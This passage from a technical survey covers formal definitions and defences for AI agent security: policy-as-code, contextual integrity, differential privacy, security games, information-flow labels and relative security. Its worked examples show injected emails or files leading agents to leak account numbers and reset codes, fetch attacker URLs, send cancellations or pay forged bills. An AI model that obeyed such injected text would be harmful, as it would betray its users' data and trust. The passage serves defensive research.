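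Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a working system that translates written rules into code. One model writes Cedar policies, a conventional program checks them for errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether they match the original meaning. Mondl and colleagues tested the policies on recorded runs of an agent that handles medical records. Among runs with no attacker, the policies blocked 94% to 100% of those in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take these rates as evidence that their policies cover more of the written rules than earlier hand-coded checks did. But a policy that forbade all changes would have scored at least as well, and they did not measure whether the agent could still do its work. Two of the most common reasons for blocking were that the agent had not restated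 the patient's details and that it had not obtained confirmation, and an agent in a recording cannot go back and do either.

### Settling for one direction

Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that enforcement needs only one direction of the criterion. A policy is safe to enforce if the statement authorises everything the policy permits, even if the policy also forbids some legitimate actions.

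Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes several formal versions. A strict one requires a certificate from the client and a signed token authorising payments, while a weaker one requires only the certificate. Let u be a strict version already known to be safe, and v a weaker one. The only additional situations that v allows are

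v ∧ ¬u

so v is safe as well if all of these situations satisfy the original rule. Here they are requests with a certificate but no payment token. If the service has to follow a card-industry standard that demands proof of payment-specific authorisation, those requests do not count as authenticated, and the search stops at the strict version.

A conventional solver works out which versions are stricter, and a language model answers the question about the additional situations at each step. Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is safe if the model never wrongly answers yes. Wrongly answering no only makes the policy stricter than necessary. Experts judged the results safe in all 20 cloud-security cases they examined. When the same model instead judged whole formulas one at a time, it chose an unsafe formula in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%.

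The assumption that the model never wrongly answers yes does not always hold. Among another 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe results, and they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged. Still, an attacker who cannot write the original rule or its context cannot cause these errors and can only look for and exploit them. The method also does not guarantee a useful policy.

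### Contextual integrity

All of these methods assume that there is a fact about what the user's words authorise. One possible standard for determining this comes from the study of privacy. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of its setting. The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information may be passed on. In the email assistant example, the recipient and the transmission principle distinguish a legitimate transfer of the account number from a leak.

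In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis describes the theory as a two-step test. The first step is to check whether an information flow fits established norms, using those of a similar older setting if the technology is new. A flow that breaks these norms is suspect but may still pass the second step, which is to check whether it serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting.

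Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Even if the norm is clear that the agent should pay if the head has approved and not otherwise, the agent may be unable to tell whether the claim is true.

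They prove a simple result about such cases. Take two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a real approval and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent must pay with the same probability p in both. It then makes a mistake with probability p in the false case and 1 − p in the genuine case, and

p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. An agent that pays only 10% of such claims refuses 90% of the genuine ones. The theorem no longer applies if the agent can distinguish the two situations, for instance by checking a digital signature or a trusted record of approvals. In the refund case, then, contextual integrity does define the breach, and it identifies the fact that the agent needs to verify.

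The theory helps less when the norm is in doubt. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Suppose this is true, but the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. Confirming might serve the user's interests, but it goes beyond the request, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is a breach. Diamantis cites critics who say that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes earlier work that expressed privacy norms in formal logic, but people had to supply the norms, so the grounding problem remains.

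Norms may be easier to establish within a single organisation. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, employees with the same corporate privacy training largely agreed about what an agent should share. This is some reason to think contextual integrity could work as a standard for a company's own agent, but it is weaker evidence for an agent that deals with many organisations and cultures.

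### Breaches that designers can define now

A designer can forbid sending a password to a stranger without defining "sensitive" in general. Software with access to the user's stored passwords and a list of approved recipients can block any message that contains one of those passwords and is addressed to anyone not on the list. This definition of a breach is exact but narrow, since it misses a password that the agent has spelled out in words. A stricter rule would forbid an agent from writing to strangers at all once it has read a password.

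Hong and colleagues make a broader case for such rules. In three benchmarks, covering customer service, a car's voice assistant and medical records, they judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a ticket for a flight that has already departed. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checks in code eliminated these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

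However, all three agents have narrow jobs. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents in the review had verifiable rules that applied across tasks. A language model drafted the medical rules, so they may not match what a hospital would want. Code could not enforce some requirements, such as a ban on offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it". A designer could instead block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", which is easy to check but would also block it for a customer who asks for "some money back".

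Exact rules can also limit the damage from a bad translation. *ActGov* (2026) combines permissions for the current task with invariants, which are rules that hold for every task. The invariants still apply if the task permissions are too broad, and the system proves that any policy update preserves them before using it. One invariant forbids outbound network actions that result from untrusted content. Enforcing it requires knowing which content led to an action.

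## Security defined as a game, and the model of differential privacy

Ordinary code can check whether a message contains a stored password, but it cannot decide whether a message reveals something sensitive. Differential privacy, which the organisers of the NeurIPS workshop offered as a comparison, does not require that decision. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, regardless of what the output means.

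### How differential privacy works

*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) begins with a researcher who holds medical records and wants to let others analyse them. Removing the names is not enough, because the remaining details often identify the patients. Answering only questions about totals is not enough either, because somebody could ask how many people in the data have a certain disease, and then how many have it and are not 84-year-old jazz saxophonists. If the data include exactly one such saxophonist, the difference between the two answers reveals whether that person has the disease.

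Differential privacy prevents this with random noise. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a data set and produces an output, and let x and x′ be neighbouring data sets, meaning that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such x and x′ and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ

When δ is zero, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with a person's true record as with another record in its place. A smaller ε means more privacy. The term δ is roughly the probability that this protection fails completely.

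Suppose the data cover 10,000 patients and somebody asks how many have the disease. Changing one record changes the true count by at most one. The researcher adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of one patient away from zero. Adding this noise satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1, so the count stays accurate enough for most purposes.

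The guarantee of differential privacy holds even if the attacker knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, so it does not rely on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. But it assumes that whoever holds the data is honest and adds the noise correctly.

Two properties make the definition practical. The first is that nothing anyone does with the output afterwards can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker applies a function to the output, the outputs that lead to any given conclusion form one of the sets T, which the definition already covers. The second is composition. If two procedures with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ use the same data and independent noise, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of two probabilities, so one record can change it by a factor of at most

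e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂)

Ten answers at ε = 0.1 thus have a combined ε of at most 1, so the data owner can set a total privacy budget and subtract each answer's ε from it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy a relatively mature technology. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it.

### What an attacker can still guess

One can also write the guarantee as a security game. The attacker chooses two neighbouring data sets. A referee picks one by tossing a coin, runs M on it and hands over the output, and the attacker guesses which data set it was. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, one data set was at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the other to produce that output. The attacker's best guess is the likelier one, which is right with probability at most

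e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the general bound on the attacker's advantage, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.46, which an attacker can reach in some cases.

The bound also covers membership inference, in which an attacker has a particular record and wants to know whether a model's training data included it. A hospital's model might be trained only on patients with one disease, for example, so membership would reveal a diagnosis. An attacker who wrongly accuses only 0.1% of outside records can correctly identify at most e^ε times that share of the real members, again leaving δ aside:

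| ε | Highest rate of correct guesses | Most members identified at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |

An advantage of 0.46 would be unacceptable in encryption. Differential privacy has to allow it because the attacker and the honest analyst read the same output, whereas the receiver of an encrypted message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Vadhan shows that ε cannot usefully be smaller than 1/n for a data set of n records. One can change any data set into any other in at most n steps, one record at a time, much as Goldwasser and Micali's proof changed a message one bit at a time. Each step changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is below 1/n, the total factor is below 2.72, so the output is nearly the same for all possible data and the analyst learns almost nothing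 from it.

Vadhan requires δ to be far smaller than 1/n, because a procedure that published one random record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

Even without differential privacy, known attacks often do poorly on language models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that a strong attack on models trained in the typical way scored under 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect inference scores 1. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that researchers had overstated the power of the same attack against models whose developers take ordinary precautions against overfitting. But an attack with a low average score can still identify a few records almost with certainty. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models*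 (2026) explains that researchers therefore prefer to score attacks at very low false-alarm rates, as in the last column of the table. The table holds for all attacks, including those that nobody has tried and that such tests therefore don't cover.

Resistance to membership inference alone would be a weaker goal. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) constructs a training procedure that limits a membership attacker's advantage to at most 1/√n, yet lets another attacker learn a property of the training data as a whole with certainty.

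### What differential privacy does not protect

Differential privacy does not hide facts about the population. In Vadhan's example, an attacker learns from a differentially private study that smoking is associated with lung cancer, knows that you smoke, and concludes that you are more likely to get the disease. The attacker would have learned this even if you had not taken part.

Differential privacy protects groups less well than individuals. For a group of k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε, so a secret that appears in many records has little protection. The definition of a record therefore matters as much as the value of ε.

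### A language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. At each training step, the software works out how each piece of text would change the model's weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Composition then gives the total privacy loss over all 100,000 steps. Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so it covers the published weights and every answer the model gives.

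The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. An attacker trying to tell whether a given sequence was in the training data is therefore right at most 88% of the time. The developers also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

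The choice of record matters here because the developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. For seven copies together, the general rule guarantees only ε = 14, at which an attacker could be right almost every time. δ is also larger than Vadhan would allow. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so δ is slightly above 1/n. Training with this kind of noise does not publish random sequences, but ε and δ alone do not rule that out.

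Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. This follows from the definition of differential privacy, but it also makes the model less useful, since many rare facts are not private. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, from 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 39.1%, below both Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). The developers estimate that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training.

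The model also makes unsupported claims about what it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma (39.1%), although its training predated all of those Wikipedia articles. The checker was a language model, and its verdicts on individual claims often differed from those of human judges. However, in a separate experiment with another model, the human judges also found more unsupported claims after private training.

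Ramesh and colleagues then trained the small GPT-2 model on invented facts. The model learned none of them at ε ≤ 13, even those it was trained on 900 times. VaultGemma's TriviaQA score shows that much larger private training runs can do better, but nobody has shown how often a fact must appear in a run of that size for the model to learn it.

Some of this sacrifice may be for protection that a service does not need. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training defends against an attacker who has the weights, while most deployed models expose only their answers. The threat model of an attacker with the weights does fit VaultGemma, because its weights are public.

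### A game for everything an AI system does

Differential privacy cannot protect the email assistant in the same way. Vadhan notes that differential privacy is unachievable when the purpose is to act on a specific individual, and the assistant works for one person. If no single email could noticeably change the assistant's output, the assistant could not summarise an email.

Villa and colleagues propose a much broader game. They call any system that works in two phases an AIOracle. In the first phase, LEARN, the system draws training data from a set called source, which represents everything there is to learn, and trains a model on the data over one or more rounds. In the second, INFER, the system computes a result from a prompt, a context and the model. The context includes things like the developer's instructions and the contents of emails.

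A predicate φ determines which results are acceptable. Its value, φ(prompt, context, result), is 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. The predicate covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, since a result may be unacceptable because it leaks a secret, is false or is missing.

The system is p-complete if it gives an acceptable result with probability at least p for every efficient algorithm B that chooses the prompt and the context. B can read the source code but cannot see the trained model.

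Four flags state what the attacker can do: see the model (see_model), change the training data (inject_learn), choose the context (inject_infer), and send the model queries (black_box). The first two can be set separately for each training round. The game then runs as follows:

1. In each round, the system draws its training data. If inject_learn is set for that round, the attacker may replace them.
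2. The system trains the model on the data. If see_model is set, the attacker sees the outcome.
3. After the last round, the attacker may query the model if black_box is set.
4. The attacker chooses a prompt and a context. If inject_infer is not set, the system discards the context and uses an empty one.
5. The system runs INFER and obtains a result.
6. The attacker wins if φ rejects the result, unless a second predicate, ψ, classes the win as trivial.

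The attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

and the system is secure if no efficient attacker's advantage exceeds a stated bound. The amount subtracted, 1 − p, is meant to be the rate at which the system fails without an attacker.

The game lets a designer compare poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection on one scale, and requires the designer to state which flags a defence assumes. Villa and colleagues also use it to prove that, under certain conditions, a system in which one model proposes results and a second model checks them is secure if each model is secure on its own.

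### Who decides whether the attacker won

In the encryption game, the referee compares two bits to see who won. Here the referee would have to compute φ, and Villa and colleagues state that nobody can. They add that φ depends on whose standard is applied, because users, developers and regulators may disagree about what is acceptable. For example, if a provider wants its model to claim that elephants can fly, that claim satisfies the provider's φ.

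A proof can still treat φ as given, as the theorem about the two models does. But nobody can run the game to measure an attacker's advantage, and two teams who prove their systems secure may have different predicates in mind. Specifying φ still requires solving the original problem of defining a breach. To get a guarantee about a real system, a designer would have to replace φ with a narrower predicate that a program can check, such as a rule about stored passwords.

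Choosing the predicate ψ requires similar judgement. Villa and colleagues introduce it so that an attacker does not win merely by training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. But an attacker who plants a backdoor does much the same thing, training the model to misbehave on a certain phrase and then using the phrase. A useful ψ must exclude the first case but still count the backdoor as a win. Villa and colleagues say which information ψ should depend on, but not how to separate the two cases.

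### A baseline that includes prompt injection

The definition of completeness covers every efficient B, including one that writes malicious contexts. Villa and colleagues observe that the completeness game is the security game with only inject_infer set. An attacker who injects prompts but can neither see nor query the model therefore never has a positive advantage.

Suppose an email takes over the assistant 40% of the time, and its author needed no access to the model to write it. Some B could produce the same email, so p is at most 0.6. The baseline 1 − p is then at least 0.4, and the attacker's advantage is at most 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. By this definition the assistant is perfectly secure against the email, and the problem shows up only as low completeness.

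The baseline also includes any attack that B develops on its own copy of a model and that works on the real one. B trains such a copy in one of Villa and colleagues' proofs. B could also multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Unless φ accepts "I don't know", p is then close to 0. An attacker's advantage can never exceed p, so no attack could show more than a tiny advantage.

Together, p and the bound on attackers' advantage limit how often the system gives an unacceptable result. If p is 0.99 and no attacker's advantage exceeds 0.01, that happens at most 2% of the time against any attacker with the given flags. Calling a system "secure" means little without stating p, because the definition requires only "at least p". Every system is therefore 0-complete, and with p = 0 every system is secure.

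A better baseline would be the failure rate on ordinary prompts with honest contexts. The advantage would then measure the harm that an injected email adds, though somebody would have to specify which prompts and contexts are ordinary. As the example of the bank account number showed, φ would also need the author of each part of the context as an input, and it now receives only the text.

### Whether secrecy conflicts with usefulness

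Villa and colleagues also argue that secrecy of the training data, as researchers now define it, fundamentally conflicts with completeness. They use a game from Salem and colleagues in which the attacker supplies n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. The attacker then receives the trained model and guesses which candidate was in the data. Let α be the amount by which the attacker's rate of correct guesses can exceed one half.

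Their proof concerns a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures to call cats "a" and dogs "b". If every label in the training data were swapped, it should learn to call cats "b" and dogs "a" equally well. One can get from the first data set to the second by swapping one label at a time. Each swap changes the probability of any given answer by at most 2α, or an attacker could detect the swap by asking the classifier about a new picture. Over n swaps, the probability of answering "a" for a cat must fall from p to 1 − p, so

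p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nα, and therefore p ≤ ½ + nα

If α is negligible in the cryptographic sense, nα is negligible too, and the classifier is hardly better than a coin toss.

The proof is sound, but the conflict depends on requiring α to be negligible. Differential privacy at ε = 1 allows α to be as large as 0.23. With 10,000 pictures, the upper bound on p is then about 2,300, which does not restrict a probability. For the classifier to be right 95% of the time, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.45/n, which is 0.000045 for 10,000 pictures.

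A simple case shows that strong privacy and accuracy can coexist. Suppose the classifier can already sort the pictures into two kinds and only has to learn which kind is called "a". It can count the labels for one kind, add Laplace noise, and then take the majority. At ε = 0.1 the noise is about 14 votes in a count of thousands, so the classifier almost always learns the right name. An attacker guesses a single label correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

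The theorem is thus a rediscovery of the limit that Vadhan describes, proved by the same step-by-step argument. That limit is why differential privacy uses a constant ε. VaultGemma's scores show that a real conflict remains, but it is a matter of degree. Villa and colleagues make a stronger objection, that such definitions treat every training example as confidential. Removing only the confidential examples before training would reduce accuracy less, but somebody would first have to identify them, which again requires judgement.

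### Games that a program can referee

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define three narrower games and run them. In each, an attacker controls some of the text an agent reads, and a program decides who won by searching the agent's output for a marker:

- **Instruction integrity:** a document contains an instruction to output a certain code word. The attacker wins if the code word appears.
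- **Retrieval confidentiality:** the agent answers a question about one customer, but its context also holds another customer's record with a secret string. The attacker wins if the string appears.
- **Capability integrity:** the output of a tool tells the agent to use a forbidden tool. The attacker wins if the agent names the forbidden action.

Every attack has a control, which is the same request without the malicious text. The advantage is the rate of violations under attack minus the rate in the controls. The controls exclude the attack, so using them as the baseline avoids the problem in the AIOracle definition.

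Alpay and Alpay ran two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with five defences and with none, for 576 runs. One defence was to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. With this defence, the secret string leaked in 9 of 16 attacks, compared with 3 of 16 with no defence. Removing the other customer's record from the context stopped the leaks. In the third game, the models named the forbidden action in 15 of 16 attacks with no defence, and in none when a filter removed the forbidden tool from what they read. We can learn little about the defences from the first game, because the attack never worked on the undefended models.

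The models were very small, the runs were few, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences. Alpay and Alpay state that a violation proves a system insecure in that game, but finding no violations does not prove it secure. An agent that paraphrased the other customer's secret, or did harm that nobody had marked, would pass.

Another proven result does not depend on the attacker's skill. If a defence removes every copy of a marker before the model reads the text, the marker can appear in the output only if the model invents it, which is very unlikely for a long random string. But the defence must know what to remove. The benchmark supplies this information through labels on each task, which identify the customer who owns a record and the tool that is forbidden.

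## Security defined by the flow of information

A definition from 1982 compares two runs of the same system with different secrets. If changing the secret changes what the attacker sees, the secret has leaked. This covers leaks in any form, including paraphrases, which a search for markers misses.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer called this property noninterference. Let s stand for the secret inputs, a for the inputs that the attacker sees or chooses, and out(s, a) for everything the attacker observes. A system has the property if, for every a and every pair of secrets s and s′,

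out(s, a) = out(s′, a)

If the system makes random choices, the two sides are probability distributions, and the requirement is the same as differential privacy with ε and δ both zero. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says it has worked well for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

In the email assistant example, s is the account number, a is the attacker's email, and out is every message that reaches the attacker. Suppose the assistant runs twice with the same malicious email, once with account number 1234 and once with 5678. If it obeys the email, the attacker receives different messages, so noninterference fails. Noninterference would also fail if the assistant spelled the number out in words or sent only the last digit. If the assistant instead sends the number only to an accountant, as the user asked, the attacker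 receives the same messages in both runs, so noninterference allows the transfer.

The same definition covers integrity if s is the untrusted text and out is the assistant's tool calls. The email may then affect the summary the user reads, but not which tools the assistant calls or what it passes to them.

Both versions are too strict for many useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers every emailed meeting request with its owner's free times. An attacker can send a request too, and the reply depends on the calendar, so noninterference fails even though the assistant is doing what its owner wants.

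Enforcement is also difficult because the definition compares pairs of runs, while a monitor observes only one. If an outgoing message contains the digits 1234, the monitor cannot observe what the message would have been with a different account number, so it needs some record of where the digits came from.

### Labels and how they spread

Information-flow control provides this record by attaching labels to data and tracking them through a computation. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use two basic labels, S for secret and U for untrusted. A value can carry both, one or neither. When a program combines two values x and y, the result carries the labels of both:

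label(result) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

Each tool can then check labels before it acts. A tool that sends email to outsiders might refuse any message with the label S.

Labels must also account for the conditions that determine what a program does. Suppose a program sends the word "hello" if the account balance is above £10,000 and otherwise sends nothing. The word is public, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above £10,000. The software must therefore add the condition's label to anything that happens because of it. This rule still misses some leaks, because a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, and software that labels assignments as they run cannot label one that never runs. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found it again in the interpreter of CaMeL, a leading design for secure agents.

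In an ordinary program, many values don't affect each other, so most carry few labels. A language model computes each token from everything in its context window, and nobody can currently prove that a given token is independent of a given part of the window. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the only safe assumption is that the output carries every label in the input. Labels therefore soon accumulate until everything carries all of them, a problem known as label explosion.

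This happens to the email assistant as soon as its context window contains both the account number (S) and a stranger's email (U). Everything it writes afterwards carries both labels. A rule against sending secrets to outsiders now blocks every outgoing message, even one that contains only "thank you". A rule against acting on untrusted text blocks every tool call, including those the user asked for.

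*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research on smaller labels. The first is to replace each label with a measure of how much information the output carries about an input. The second is to remove or alter an input and observe whether the agent's actions change. The third is to study the model's internal workings to get a faithful description of its computation, then track labels through it. The second is probably the easiest to try, but it gives evidence about the inputs tested, whereas noninterference covers every email an attacker could write.

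A designer can also decide how finely to label the context, for example by giving all text from one website the same label. Finer labels do not prevent the explosion if the model still reads everything together.

### Declassification and endorsement

Strict label rules would stop agents from doing many legitimate tasks, so information-flow systems allow two kinds of exception. Declassification lets a program release chosen secret information, such as the free times in a calendar. Endorsement lets it treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for some purpose.

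Garby and colleagues give an example of endorsement in which an agent classifies an incoming email and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The category depends on an untrusted email, so it carries the label U, and the sending tool would reject it. The programmer can endorse it after checking that it belongs to a fixed list. If the list has eight categories, an attacker who controls the email can choose among eight subject lines, so the attacker has at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. Endorsing an account number from an emailed invoice is much riskier, because the attacker could supply any number.

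Somebody must decide which exceptions to allow. For declassification, this means writing a release policy for each task, which brings back the difficulty of translating a user's request into formal rules. Digital signatures can help by showing who wrote a document, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that they do not show that its contents are safe or correct.

### LLMbda, a language for agents

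One way to limit label explosion is to give the model several separate conversations, so that untrusted text enters only some of them. Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language that lets programmers do this. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions.

An LLMbda program can send text to a model, receive a reply, and run the reply as code. It can also clear a conversation or fork it, which means working in a temporary copy and then returning to the original. Every value has a label, and each conversation carries the labels of everything sent to it. Code from a reply inherits the conversation's label, so a model that has read untrusted text cannot write code whose results are labeled trusted. The language also has commands for testing labels and for endorsement, which has no effect inside untrusted code.

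In one example, a user asks an agent to find an email about a meeting and send its author a reminder. An attacker has added text to the email asking for a cancellation notice instead. An agent that did everything in one conversation sent the cancellation. The safer LLMbda agent asks the model to write a program for the task before anything untrusted enters the conversation. That program contains the subject and body of the reminder, and it has a model read the email in a forked and cleared conversation only to extract the sender's address. The sending tool checks that the subject and body are free of the label U, and the reminder goes out. The recipient's address still carries U, so the attacker might be able to redirect the message but cannot change its subject or body.

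#### The noninterference theorem

Language models are random and agent programs may never finish, so Garby and colleagues had to adapt the definition of noninterference. Take any program and any two starting points that look the same to a given observer, for example because they differ only in secrets. Let μ and ν be the resulting distributions over what the observer sees at the end. Each may add up to less than 1, because some runs do not finish or fail a label check. The two are compatible if there is a third function ω such that, for every outcome q,

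μ(q) ≤ ω(q), ν(q) ≤ ω(q), and the values of ω add up to at most 1

Suppose that with one secret the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.6, and the run otherwise does not finish. With another secret, the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.4. These distributions are compatible, since ω can give 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". If the second secret instead gave "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each, ω would have to give at least 0.6 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no". These add up to 1.1, so the distributions would not be compatible.

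The theorem is that the two distributions are always compatible, for every observer and every LLMbda program without endorsement. If a program always finishes, the two distributions are therefore identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, which is 0.25 in the first example.

To prove this, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any part of the computation once its label rises above what the observer may see and leaves a blank in its place. Under this method, two starting points that look alike to the observer give the same distribution. Skipping can only make a program finish more often, so this distribution is at least as large as both of the original distributions at every outcome and can serve as ω.

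A second theorem covers programs that use endorsement. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data, but the guarantee for secrets holds no matter how a program uses endorsement.

#### Assumptions and machine-checking

The theorems hold even if the model misbehaves, but they assume that each reply depends only on the conversation so far. A provider that carried information from one conversation into another could break the guarantee. The developer must also label every source correctly and put the right checks in the tools. In the theory, all data sources are part of the program, whereas a real bank or website is outside it.

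The theorems also allow each run to leak a little information by failing to finish. A loop that keeps restarting failed runs could reveal a secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda, a programmer can write this loop inside the language, where labels follow the error messages from one attempt to the next. The theorems would not cover a person restarting failed runs by hand.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean and proved that, if the model's replies follow the assumed probabilities, the interpreter produces the distribution of outcomes that the theory predicts. Checking by machine is valuable because small errors in label tracking, such as the one Fenton described, are easy to miss. Lean treats the network request to the model as an unknown fixed function, so the proofs do not cover the code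 that makes the request. They also cannot show that a developer chose sensible labels.

Garby and colleagues tested a banking agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. In about two thirds of the pairs, the attack was easy to resist because it needed actions that would never appear in a program written before the agent read the attacker's text. The other 423 runs were harder and included both failures.

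In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the details and paid. Without endorsement it would have refused, but it would also have refused to pay genuine bills. When there were no attacks, the agent completed between 31 and 36 of 48 task runs, depending on the model. Removing endorsement, which was tested on two models, reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 on one and from 31 to 26 on the other.

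### Relative security

Dongol proposes a definition of security for agents that follow a plan. It needs neither a ban on all disclosure nor a separate release policy. A trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter carries it out. The language model helps with individual steps, such as summarising an email, and a monitor checks every tool call and every attempt to read untrusted content.

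Dongol asks whether this agent, whose model can obey injected instructions, leaks anything that an imaginary reference agent would not. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions before it is known whether the program needs them. Those researchers asked whether running ahead leaks anything that running in order would not.

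Two runs of an agent leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the first run has secret σ₁, the second has σ₂, the attacker supplies the same content in both, and the attacker observes different things. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair, some two runs of the reference agent leak the same pair. The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may supply different content. Leaving the starting memory aside, let D be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by supplying some content. Then the requirement is

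D(agent) ⊆ D(reference)

Noninterference would require D(agent) to be empty.

#### Four examples

In **Leaky Summariser**, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although its plan doesn't include fetching any. An attacker sends an email with instructions for the model to fetch a web address that includes the account number. The attacker then sees a different request for each account number. The reference agent fetches nothing, so Alice's agent is not relatively secure.

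**Fenced Summariser** is the same agent with a monitor that removes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model still attempts the request, but the monitor blocks it, so the attacker sees nothing. This agent is relatively secure. It also satisfies noninterference, since the plan sends nothing to anyone.

In **Meeting Reply**, Alice allows her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who has not requested a meeting sends an email with an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. The agent has broken Alice's rule. But the attacker could have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent by sending a genuine meeting request, so the agent is relatively secure against this instruction.

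In **Reset Code**, the agent also holds a private reset code from another task. The attacker's email asks for the code as well as the calendar, and the agent sends both. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so relative security fails.

The last two examples match a common intuition that what matters is the harm an injection adds. A designer can also use the comparison to limit what the agent reveals in total. If the designer proves that the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, and that the real agent is relatively secure, then the real agent also reveals at most the calendar. The designer can prove the first claim without considering prompt injection.

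#### Three parts of the threat model

Whether an agent counts as secure depends on three choices. The first is what the attacker observes. Dongol's basic attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that arrive. A second kind of attacker also sees their timing, and a third may see requests that the monitor refused, for instance in a public log.

The second choice is how much control the attacker has over the model. The attacker decides which texts the model treats as instructions, which tool calls those texts trigger, and when the model follows them. The calls may contain anything in the agent's memory, but the timing must follow a schedule fixed in advance, so whether the model follows an instruction cannot depend on a secret.

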